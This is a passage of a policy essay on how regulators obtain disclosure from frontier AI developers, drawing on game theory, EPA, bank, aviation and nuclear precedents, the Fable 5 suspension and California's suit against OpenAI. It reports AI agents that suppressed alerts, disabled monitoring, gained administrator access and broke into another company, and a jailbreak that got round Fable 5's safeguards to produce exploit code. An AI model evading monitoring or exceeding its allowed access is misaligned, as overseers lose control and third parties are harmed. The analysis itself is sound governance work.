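When both cooperate, the firm finds a cheaper way to cut pollution and the agency accepts it. The agency could do even better by waiting until the firm had made those changes and then also insisting on the legally required equipment. The firm could do better by exaggerating its cuts. If they met only once, the firm would evade, the agency would enforce every rule, and the result would be 75 tons and a bill of $3 million.

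Scholz proposes that the agency enforce strictly against any firm that evaded in the last round and be flexible with the others. Under this strategy, called tit for tat, the agency punishes evasion at once and forgives a firm as soon as it complies. Compliance is then the firm's best choice if it gives the next round a weight above 0.5. That weight is the usual discount for waiting multiplied by the chance of a next round. A firm whose capital costs 20% a year, and which expects to deal with the agency indefinitely, has a weight of about 0.8.

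Slow detection weakens this. If an agency takes two years to learn what a firm did, Scholz treats each round as lasting two years, which lowers the weight to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. With four-year rounds, the weight would be 0.41 and the firm would evade. An AI developer whose models change every few months may find it easy to hide its conduct for four years if inspectors see only the latest model.

### What an election or an expiring contract does

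The agency in Scholz's example can still inspect a firm after falling out with it. A regulator that relies on voluntary access may not be able to. Suppose access is worth 3 to it in every period, while a crackdown is worth 10 once and ends access for good. If w is the weight on the next period, restraint is worth

3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3 / (1 − w),

which is at least 10 only if w is 0.7 or more.

An official who values next year at 0.9 of this year and is sure of staying in office passes this test. Before an election that he has a 30% chance of losing, the weight he gives next year falls to 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and a crackdown becomes the better choice. To pass, he needs at least a 78% chance of staying in office. If a popular lawsuit would also help his campaign, so that a crackdown is worth 15, the required weight rises to 0.8 and he needs an 89% chance.

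A contract with a fixed end is worse, because in its last period the weight is 0. A developer that expects a crackdown in that period will withdraw one period earlier. That earlier period then becomes the last one, and the same reasoning applies again, so in theory the arrangement never starts. A high enough chance of renewal prevents this, and at a discount of 0.9 that chance again has to be at least 78%. The parties could also renew early, so that the agreement always has at least a year left.

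These calculations assume that the official personally bears the gains and losses. Career staff who expect to be at the agency for 20 years have a weight closer to 0.9 whoever wins the election, which is a reason to leave decisions about findings to them. Even they may be unable to hold back after a disaster. Scholz observes that agencies under public pressure tend to crack down on all firms, whatever their record of cooperation.

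### A discount for reporting oneself

Regulators can also encourage disclosure by reducing the fine for faults that developers report themselves. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how large the reduction should be. If a regulator would detect a fault with probability 0.2 and fine the developer 10, staying silent costs 2 on average, so a developer that reports the fault should pay no more than 2. Setting the reduced fine at 2 preserves deterrence, because a developer considering breaking a rule expects to pay 2 either way. The regulator also saves the expense of finding the fault, and the developer pays a known fine instead of risking a larger one.

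The rule covers only faults that the developer already knows about, and some developers may prefer not to look for others. Suppose an internal audit costs 0.5 and has a 40% chance of finding a fault. If a fault costs the developer 2 on average when it doesn't look, not looking costs 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 on average. Looking and then reporting costs 0.5 + 0.4 × R on average, where R is the penalty for a reported fault, so a developer that cares only about money will look only if R is at most 0.75.

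A discount from one regulator may also be useless if others can read the report. Suppose two regulators would each impose a fine of 10, and each has a 0.2 chance of hearing about the fault if the developer stays silent. Silence then costs the developer 4 on average. If it reports to one regulator and the second learns of it, it owes the second regulator 10 even if the first waives its fine. So a federal discount that leaves states free to use the same report may persuade hardly any developers to come forward.

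### Escalating sanctions and the charge of capture

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite developed tit for tat into a pyramid of increasingly severe sanctions. A regulator starts by persuading. If that fails, it sends a warning, then seeks civil penalties, then criminal ones, and finally suspends or revokes the firm's licence. It returns to milder measures when the firm cooperates. Most cases should end with the milder measures because firms know how severe the regulator's sanctions can become. A regulator whose only sanction is closing the firm is in a weak position, since nobody believes it would do so over a minor breach.

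Critics object that this invites capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The same officials deal with the same firms for years and can forgive violations at their discretion, so outsiders can't easily tell forgiveness from favouritism. In Scholz's pollution example, if the political support an agency gets from industry for being lenient is worth more to it than 25 tons of pollution, the agency is lenient whatever firms do, and every firm evades.

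Ayres and Braithwaite accept that the conditions that encourage cooperation also encourage regulatory capture. They propose bringing in a third party, such as an environmental group or a trade union. It would get all the information the regulator gets, a seat in the negotiations, and the same right as the regulator to take the firm to court. Groups could compete for the role, so a firm would gain little by winning over one of them.

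An independent evaluator could do part of this job in AI by seeing what the regulator sees and saying publicly when the regulator is too lenient. But it would be hard to get agreement to give several competing groups full information about how a company trains its models. Milder enforcement steps are also missing at present, since the federal testing centre can't fine anyone and an attorney general's usual next step after a subpoena is a lawsuit.

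Sanctioning one firm also affects how other firms behave. Shimshack and Ward (2005) studied US pulp and paper mills and found that one additional fine reduced violations across the state by about two-thirds in the following year. Other mills responded nearly as strongly as the fined mill. A regulator that fines one developer for hiding an incident can therefore expect other developers to notice, and they would presumably notice just as quickly if it fined one for reporting an incident.

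Firms can also respond by becoming harder to inspect. Heyes (1994) cites extensive anecdotal evidence of this from environmental regulation. A developer might tell staff to discuss incidents by phone rather than in writing.

### What happened when polluters could report themselves

Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced penalties for companies that report their own violations. Under its Audit Policy, a company that reports a violation within 21 days of discovering it, and normally corrects it within 60, can avoid the entire portion of the penalty based on the violation's seriousness. The EPA waives only 75% of that portion if the company found the problem by luck rather than through a systematic audit. The larger reduction gives companies a reason to look for violations, which Kaplow and Shavell's basic rule doesn't. The EPA can still recover whatever the company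 gained by breaking the rules, and the policy excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious harm.

*Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) studied the US Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy, which reduces penalties for companies that report their own violations. It compared facilities that reported themselves with ones that didn't. Facilities were more likely to report if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, and if state law gave them immunity for what they reported. So reduced penalties seem to work best when companies also think they might get caught.

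*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011) found that regulators later inspected companies less often if they had reported their own violations, and that these companies' compliance and environmental performance improved. This suggests that most weren't confessing to small violations to hide larger ones. But companies chose whether to report, and those that did may have been planning to improve anyway.

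A third study, *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), used data on facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Companies that promised to police themselves were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them closely and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat. Companies with poor records were less likely to follow through. A regulator that relaxed its inspections of every AI developer that promised to reform would thus misjudge those with poor records most often.

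### Secrecy in bank supervision

Examiners from US regulators work full time inside the largest banks. Their ratings and criticisms are confidential supervisory information, which belongs to the regulator, and even the bank may not publish it without permission. This confidentiality lets banks be more candid and keeps a poor rating from frightening depositors into withdrawing their money.

Examiners don't always act on what they hear. In January 2010 the chief examiner at Wells Fargo asked the head of its retail bank about more than 700 whistleblower complaints concerning staff who gamed their sales targets. More than six years later, in September 2016, regulators and the city of Los Angeles fined the bank $185 million for opening accounts that customers hadn't asked for. The regulator's own review in 2017 found no sign that examiners had pursued the cause of the complaints.

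Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory warnings when it failed in March 2023, about three times as many as similar banks had, according to the Federal Reserve's review. Its investors and uninsured depositors couldn't see any of them. Publishing the warnings might have forced the bank to act sooner, or started the run sooner.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal et al., 2014) measures leniency by comparing how federal and state examiners rate the same banks. The two take turns inspecting many state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule, and federal examiners lowered ratings about twice as often as state examiners. Outsiders can't make this comparison for an AI developer that deals with only one inspector.

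### Immunity for pilots

In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began inviting pilots and controllers to report their own mistakes. They were reluctant to confess to the body that could take away their licences, so in 1976 the FAA arranged for NASA, which has no power over pilots, to collect the reports and remove names. A pilot who reports within 10 days can avoid a fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent and the FAA has found no other violation by that pilot in the previous five years. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. NASA has received more than two million reports.

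That number shows that pilots trust the system, but it doesn't measure how safe flying is. Michal Tamuz found in 1987 that pilots reported more incidents after the FAA introduced computers that detected aircraft flying too close together. Pilots were now more likely to get caught, so immunity was worth more to them. This is what Kaplow and Shavell's rule would predict. A rise in incident reports from AI developers could likewise reflect better detection rather than more incidents.

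Airlines also run their own reporting programmes with the FAA and the pilots' unions. American Airlines' programme lapsed in 2008 because the company and the union couldn't agree on how far the airline could discipline pilots who reported. The parties knew from experience that the programme was useful, but it was suspended for months and resumed only the following year.

### Peer review at nuclear plants

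After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, US nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect each other. Teams that include staff from other plants visit each site about every two years. INPO doesn't publish their reports, but it rates the plants and shares the ratings at a meeting of the chief executives. The industry's insurer also considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

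Joseph Rees argued in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that this works because an accident at one plant would threaten all of them. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to around one by the mid-1990s. INPO's contribution to this drop is unclear because the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its oversight over the same period.

Peer pressure had limits. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. The Commission shut the plant in 1987 after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. The company replaced its leaders only after the shutdown and after INPO told it that its management was to blame.

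INPO gave its reports to the Commission on the condition that they stay secret. When a campaign group requested them under freedom of information law, a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the Commission could withhold them. People living near a badly rated plant therefore had no right to know its rating.

### Which limits suit AI developers

Kolt and colleagues propose a reporting system for frontier AI that borrows from several of these. Developers would tell only the government how they build their models, but would share information about risks, incidents and safeguards with the government, other developers and selected experts. Only developers that contributed would receive the others' information. Developers might also pay a deposit when they join and get it back gradually if they take part in good faith.

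Anonymous reporting works for pilots because there are hundreds of thousands of them, but it would work poorly for AI developers because only a few companies build frontier models. A report that a developer's agents had broken into another firm would identify the developer almost immediately. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that readers could sometimes guess who wrote a report, and they propose that trusted government bodies receive the names anyway. Limiting how the government may use a report is more realistic than hiding which company sent it.

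One option is a safe harbour, a rule that protects a developer from legal liability arising from what it reports. The EPA's conditions would be a sensible model because they require prompt disclosure and repair, and exclude cases of serious harm. A regulator could also promise not to use the report but remain free to act on evidence it found independently. This would keep more of the law enforceable, but a developer could argue in every case that the evidence came from its own report.

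Evaluators need protection from developers. Shayne Longpre and colleagues, in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), asked companies to promise not to sue or suspend the accounts of researchers who test models in good faith. This burdens the public much less than protecting developers does, since people injured by an AI system can still bring claims. The main drawback is that some people will pose as researchers to misuse a model. The proposal leaves out employees, but a similar promise would cover those who talk to an approved inspector.

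A safe harbour for developers can hurt people a fault has already harmed. In an invented example, every fault costs an outside company 5. Without a safe harbour, one fault in five comes to light and the injured company recovers its loss, which averages 1 per fault. With a safe harbour that also bars claims for damages, four in five come to light but nobody recovers anything. If repairing a fault prevents another 5 of harm, the extra repairs prevent an average of 0.6 × 5 = 3 per fault. Outsiders as a group gain 2 per fault, but the benefit goes to those the fault would have hurt later, and the companies already hurt lose the average of 1 they would have recovered.

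A rule that barred government penalties but still let injured people claim damages would be fairer to them. But a developer that reported a fault would then be certain to face a claim of 5, while one that stayed silent would have only a one-in-five chance of facing it, so many would stay silent. A compensation fund that all developers paid into could cover the claims, much as US reactor operators share the cost of an accident too large for one plant's insurance. Developers would then have a reason to watch each other, as members of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations do, although a careless developer would no longer bear the full cost of its own faults.

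## Government access to frontier models and the sanctions against developers

Britain and the US rely on developers' consent to inspect frontier models, while the European Union can also compel access by law. In each case, the developer has to consider whether the officials who test its model can pass their findings to officials who could punish it.

### Testing by agreement

The UK AI Security Institute can't make a developer hand over a model. When the British government founded it in 2023, it said the institute would not be a regulator. CAISI, its American counterpart, also tests models under voluntary agreements. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), these agreements focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

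Testers may examine a model's safeguards as well as its abilities. Before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the US government, the British institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total trying to break its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

The Commerce Department houses both CAISI and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls. In July 2026 the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that assessing the risks of models was CAISI's function (S&P Global, 2026). So one cabinet secretary oversees both the office that tests models and the one that can restrict them. The FAA gave pilots a clearer separation by having another agency, NASA, collect their reports.

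### Thirty days before release

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told federal agencies to design a voluntary framework for seeing models with advanced cyber capabilities before release. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models qualify, according to Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026).

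The government gets up to 30 days with a model before the developer releases it to other "trusted partners", organisations that receive it early to strengthen their defences. A May draft allowed 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

A developer can legally refuse to submit a model. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", and SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* quotes a commentator who sees no obvious basis in existing national-security law for compelling a company to do so. But according to S&P Global, Kessler warned the House committee that BIS can restrict the spread of a model if its developer ignores the process set out in the order.

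The framework was due at the start of August. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, wrote that the White House intended to keep it secret. She accepts that some tests must be classified, but wants the government to publish what makes a model subject to review, how long a review can last, who chooses the trusted partners, how a developer can appeal, and what the public will learn. Export rules show that this is possible, since for decades they have set public thresholds, such as encryption key length, while the government kept its assessment methods classified.

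De Mooy also proposes that developers be free to release a model when the review period expires, unless the government invokes a specific legal power and explains why. This would help with the last-period problem in repeated games, because officials couldn't prolong a review indefinitely to extract further concessions. It would also put pressure on testers with few staff, who might run out of time and have to let a model through.

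Public descriptions of the order mention no rule that stops prosecutors from using what testers find. According to Latham & Watkins, the order directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. It isn't clear whether this could apply to a developer whose agents broke into another company without being instructed to, since hacking offences usually require intent. A developer's lawyers would still want an answer before they let officials read its incident logs.

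### What the European Union can demand

The EU's AI Act gives its AI Office, a part of the European Commission, powers over general-purpose models that it has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026:

1. The office can require a developer to supply documents and information. It may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer first.
2. If the information isn't enough to judge whether the developer complies, or if the office is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for technical access, including to source code.
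3. It can require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing access and giving misleading information are both grounds for a fine.

This is fairly close to the pyramid of sanctions that Ayres and Braithwaite recommended. The Commission can even settle a matter by making a developer's commitments binding and declaring the matter closed. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, so the developer knows why the office is asking. But the office asks in order to get information it can use to build a case, and it can still use the answer that way.

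According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from a British defence think tank, AI companies are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator. The EU's voluntary code of practice calls on them to give outside evaluators "appropriate access" but doesn't define the term. The EU has the clearest public rules on what a regulator may do, but developers may prefer to show more to a British institute that can't punish them.

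### The Accord and state law

The White House Accord is voluntary too. OpenAI counts its November agreements with evaluators towards its commitment, but the evaluators it has brought in so far are private organisations that it chose and that can't punish it.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) generally requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. The public can't obtain these reports through records requests, but the office may pass them to other agencies. These rules do much more to keep a developer's secrets from its rivals than to protect the developer from the state.

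### Proposals that would go further

A bill in Congress, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would require transparency, independent audits and security tests, according to De Mooy. Another, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would make the Commerce Department notify congressional leaders and committees when it receives a report of a serious incident. Congress would then depend less on the department's discretion, but developers would know that any serious incident they reported to the department would soon be passed on to politicians.

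California legislators introduced two narrower bills in 2025. SB 813, in its original form, would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have given developers some protection in injury lawsuits, and this safe harbour was meant as an incentive for developers to grant access. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let people report auditors' misconduct. Neither bill would give inspectors a general right to enter a company without its consent.

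Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants the federal government to have that right. *The Frontier Scenario* illustrates the group's proposal by following an invented company, Unicorn AI, for a year. A law covers Unicorn automatically once its spending and the computing power of its next training run pass published thresholds. The company must file a safety framework within 60 days, which the regulator checks against minimum standards and then publishes.

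A team of 10 to 12 federal examiners then works on site at the company, as examiners do at the largest banks. They can read internal test results and the records of who raised which concerns with whom. They don't run the company or approve its research. Because they are there every day, they notice when a test that used to take six weeks takes two.

A separate team of specialists tests each finished model. Unicorn gives notice 45 days before it starts using a model internally, and the specialists get 30 days with a version that has no safeguards. If they find nothing in that time and don't obtain an extension for good cause, Unicorn can start using the model. In the story, Unicorn's own tests had placed the model just below a danger threshold, but the specialists find that it crosses the threshold. The lead examiner sends a findings letter, and Unicorn has seven days to answer with a plan.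 Unicorn stops its internal use of the model in the meantime because its own framework commits it to doing so.

Every quarter, Unicorn also reports the share of its research that AI systems do without people. The examiners make their own estimate, and a large gap between the two figures is a warning sign. Comparing them is a way to test a developer's honesty with little effort, provided the examiners don't get their figures from the people who prepare the company's.

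The scenario answers several of De Mooy's questions about thresholds and deadlines. Unicorn is the 12th company under the law, so placing a team at each would require 120 to 144 resident examiners, plus the specialists who test models. Stein and colleagues' rough estimate of hundreds of auditing staff therefore looks realistic.

Under this scheme, examiners start with deep access that Unicorn can't refuse. The stages are in the government's response rather than in the access, and they run from a letter to a plan to an emergency order that it should almost never need. The scheme still shares a problem with bank supervision. Because the dispute over Unicorn's model never becomes public, outsiders couldn't tell whether the regulator had settled it well or been too lenient. The scenario is fictional, so it can show how the parts fit together but not whether real examiners would resist the influence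 of the company they work in.

### Why the US government suspended Fable 5

Actual sanctions have been much less orderly. For each one, it matters where the evidence came from, whether the developer became more or less open afterwards, and whether anyone could have predicted the government's response. I start with Fable 5 because the government acted only three days after Anthropic released it.

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June it received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter barred foreign nationals anywhere from using either model without a licence, and a breach could bring criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg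 report published by News Times. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The public accounts of the cause differ, and some come from people whom reporters don't name. The letters, Anthropic's own posts and Kessler's testimony give a more reliable picture:

- **The letter of 12 June:** Lutnick noted a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the concern.
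- **The letter of 26 June:** Lutnick allowed listed organisations to use Mythos 5 again. His department had evaluated "diversion risks", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).
- **Anthropic's post of 30 June:** The order came after the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got round Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).
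- **Kessler's testimony in July:** He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He wouldn't confirm or deny a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House.

The official reason was therefore the risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models, and the most likely trigger was Amazon's report. Kessler's answer is consistent with this, since a report can prompt an evaluation. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* also mentions warnings from Amazon and other companies.

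The documents don't show why officials thought the report justified such a drastic order. An unnamed senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to their concerns, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source close to Anthropic replied that officials had asked the company to take down Fable 5 within 90 minutes without giving details, and that the company had never refused to fix anything.

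The two sides also disagree about how serious the flaw was. Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says every model it tested, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Fox Business reported that the workaround gave access to the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. Anthropic also says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. Confirmation from CAISI would be useful, but De Mooy notes that the administration had reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments.

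### What Anthropic's cooperation was worth

As far as these documents show, the evidence against Fable 5 came from another company's tests, not from the government's access before release or from voluntary disclosure by Anthropic. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. If that's right, giving the government access did not protect Anthropic when someone else found a problem three days later.

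This weakens Kessler's threat as a reason to cooperate. Suppose a developer loses 5 units from an export order. If officials would impose one on 40% of developers that refuse early access and 10% of those that grant it, granting access reduces a developer's expected loss by 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 units. If they would impose it equally often on both groups, granting access doesn't reduce the expected loss at all. The Fable 5 case gave developers watching it reason to think the two percentages were closer together than they had hoped.

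Anthropic nevertheless promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff working alongside the testers. It also promised to tell the government promptly about serious ways around its safeguards and to provide computing power for government research. In addition, it trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic says the classifier stops Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless requests.

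Lutnick agreed to drop the licence requirement. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Both models were back in use by 1 July, though Mythos 5 was still limited to approved organisations.

From the government's point of view, pressure produced deeper access in less than three weeks. But the government learned little about Anthropic's sincerity, because a developer cooperating only for show would have promised much the same if its best product had been switched off. Some of the commitments also continued work that Anthropic and the government had been doing for nearly two years.

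The government's promise was weaker. When Lutnick partly relaxed the controls on 26 June, he reserved the right to change the licence requirements again if circumstances changed, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. That is reasonable for a national-security official, but it means Anthropic gave the government more access without any assurance about the next flaw.

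### Whether Anthropic could have seen it coming

Anthropic had good reason to expect trouble of some kind. Earlier in 2026 it had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. That dispute was about how the government could use the models, not inspect them, so it isn't direct evidence about staged access. But it should have made Anthropic think officials were less likely to show restraint. Several sources also told Fox Business that the government had warned Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the first test case for the executive order.

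The form of the response was much harder to predict. Agencies had until August to write the framework, so Anthropic became the test case in June, before the rules existed. An export-control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never before used this power under a 2018 law. Other experts doubted that the law applied, because Anthropic's customers use its models remotely and the company doesn't export them. Kessler confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said this kind of letter didn't require one.

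The letter was also addressed to a single company. Representative Gregory Meeks complained at the July hearing that the government was making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone. Rival developers could read press reports about the letter, but they couldn't tell how to avoid getting one. Even those who believed the government would treat them fairly had no common knowledge of what fair treatment meant.

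As a remedy, Anthropic has proposed a common scale for rating "jailbreaks", techniques for getting round a model's safeguards, and is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. They would score each technique on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's technique would presumably score low on the first criterion if weaker models really could do the same.

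With a scale like this, both sides would know in advance which findings call for urgent action. It would not have prevented the June dispute by itself, because the parties disagreed about the facts as well as their importance. Since developers are drafting the scale, a regulator might reasonably want someone else to score the findings.

### The restricted release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had a milder experience in the same weeks. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. De Mooy describes a two-week restricted rollout in which it was unclear when the review period had started, what would justify extending it and what would happen when it ended. According to Axios, OpenAI said such reviews were not sustainable.

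This case is more closely linked to official access than the Fable 5 order is, because the restriction accompanied the government's review of the model. OpenAI agreed to the restriction and the delay was short, so it was hardly a crackdown. But the complaint suggests that even a cooperative developer finds open-ended reviews burdensome. If every new model requires another negotiation, the developer can't tell how much access it is agreeing to.

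### California's suit against OpenAI

The clearest case of disclosures leading to a sanction is California's suit against OpenAI of 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI announced it on 21 July. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta argues the attack was a foreseeable result of testing dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He sued under unfair competition and public nuisance laws that are much older than frontier AI.

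Much of the evidence came from OpenAI itself. The complaint cites the 80-odd losses of control that OpenAI reported to Bonta's office and two OpenAI publications, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an Associated Press report. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

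Bonta also alleges that nobody knows the full extent of the violations because OpenAI hasn't been transparent. A developer that published more would answer the charge of secrecy, but would also give the state more examples of dangerous behaviour.

The awkwardness comes partly from OpenAI's promises to its customers about safety. The state claims that these were deceptive, and candid reports about escaping agents are useful evidence of a gap between the promises and the facts. A developer could close that gap by reporting less or by promising less. Courts and regulators should want it to promise less, and could encourage this by counting accurate public warnings in its favour.

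The evidence may also include information OpenAI would have preferred to keep private. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June, the month before the Hugging Face attack, and that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. OpenAI said in October that it had notified affected organisations. Once a developer has notified a foreign government or another company, it can't count on keeping the incident from its own regulator.

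METR and Redwood's inquiry supplied some of the public record too, but the state also had its subpoena and OpenAI's own accounts.

OpenAI could have foreseen a suit of some kind, because its agents had attacked another company, Bonta had served a subpoena in October, and at least eight states were already suing it over harm they say ChatGPT causes to users. It would have been harder to foresee that California would cite OpenAI's research on supervision. OpenAI also had one reason to hope for leniency, which was that venture capital linked to the AI industry had helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. California attracted $366 billion of this capital in 2026, about half of it for OpenAI and Anthropic.

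The size of the penalty is still unpredictable. California wants $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities it has sued. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both, the penalty would be $400,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. If it found that both had misled a million customers and counted each customer as a violation, the penalty would be $5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and it wants a court order changing how the company works, which could matter more than the fine if it changed how OpenAI tests models.

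So far OpenAI hasn't visibly become less open. It says it will keep sharing information with Bonta's office, and it signed its agreements with the four evaluators on the day of the suit. But those agreements took weeks to negotiate, so they can't be a response to the suit. A better test will be whether OpenAI keeps publishing research as unflattering as the two reports in the complaint.

Developers can also be sued for staying silent. British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a mass school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). The case concerns reporting a user, not inspecting a model, but it increases the legal risk of silence, which a developer might otherwise consider safer after California's lawsuit.

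### Why these cases can't settle much

Fable 5 and the California suit came within about five months of each other, and each has an obvious cause besides access or disclosure. Anthropic was already in a bitter dispute with the administration, and OpenAI's agents had broken into another company. Nobody knows what would have happened to a developer that disclosed a similar fault but had neither problem.

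The number of cases in which officials found a fault and held back is also unknown. If governments had examined five models and punished one developer, the rate of restraint would be 80%. With 50 models and one punishment, it would be 98%. A developer that stood to gain 4 from opening and lose 36 in a crackdown would need a rate of restraint of 36 / (4 + 36) = 90%, so it would stay closed in the first case and open in the second. De Mooy wants yearly statistics on how many models the government reviewed and what it decided. These would let developers make this calculation and would not reveal any classified test.

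Cases of developers becoming more secretive are even harder to count than cases of restraint. If a rival of OpenAI read the California complaint and told its researchers to write less down, outsiders would see only that it had reported fewer incidents, and might conclude that its models had become safer.

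## Nuclear inspections that ended in cooperation or confrontation

Governments and nuclear inspectors have distrusted each other in this way for decades, and historians know a lot about how their disputes ended. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state without nuclear weapons promises not to build any and declares its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Inspectors check that the declaration is correct (the listed material exists) and complete (the state left nothing out). The IAEA can't punish a state, but its board, which is made up of governments, can refer one to the UN Security Council. Its inspectors are therefore in a similar position to an AI evaluator whose reports regulators read.

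### North Korea's missing plutonium, 1992–94

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not admit inspectors until 1992. That May it declared about 90 grams of plutonium, far too little for a bomb, and said it had separated the plutonium from reactor fuel in a single experiment in 1990.

Inspectors could estimate when North Korea had separated its plutonium. Fresh plutonium contains an isotope that decays into americium with a half-life of about 14 years. Separation removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since shows when it took place. About 5% of the isotope has decayed after one year and nearly 14% after three. Samples from the plant pointed to several rounds of separation over about three years, and the waste didn't match the declared plutonium either. North Korea had probably separated more plutonium than it admitted, but nobody could tell whether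 the difference was grams or kilograms.

American satellite images suggested that two undeclared sites held waste that could settle the question. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded "special inspections" of both. North Korea replied that they were military sites and accused the agency of working from American intelligence. On 12 March it gave the three months' notice required to withdraw from the treaty, but it suspended the withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect. In 1994 it unloaded the reactor in a way that destroyed much of the evidence of how long the fuel had been inside, and the US considered air strikes.

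The Agreed Framework of October 1994 put off the question that had caused the crisis. North Korea froze its plutonium plants under IAEA monitoring in return for fuel oil and a promise of two new reactors. It didn't have to account for its past nuclear activity until builders had finished a large part of the reactor project. The freeze lasted eight years. In 2002 the US accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, another route to a bomb, and North Korea expelled the inspectors. It tested a bomb in 2006.

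North Korea's records remain closed, so outsiders can only guess at its intentions in 1992. It may have expected a small confession to satisfy the agency.

### South Africa's records

South Africa's first declaration was also incomplete. It listed the country's nuclear material but didn't mention the six bombs that South Africa had secretly built and then dismantled before joining the treaty in July 1991. As in North Korea, inspectors found an apparent mismatch, because the enrichment plant's records seemed to leave some highly enriched uranium unaccounted for.

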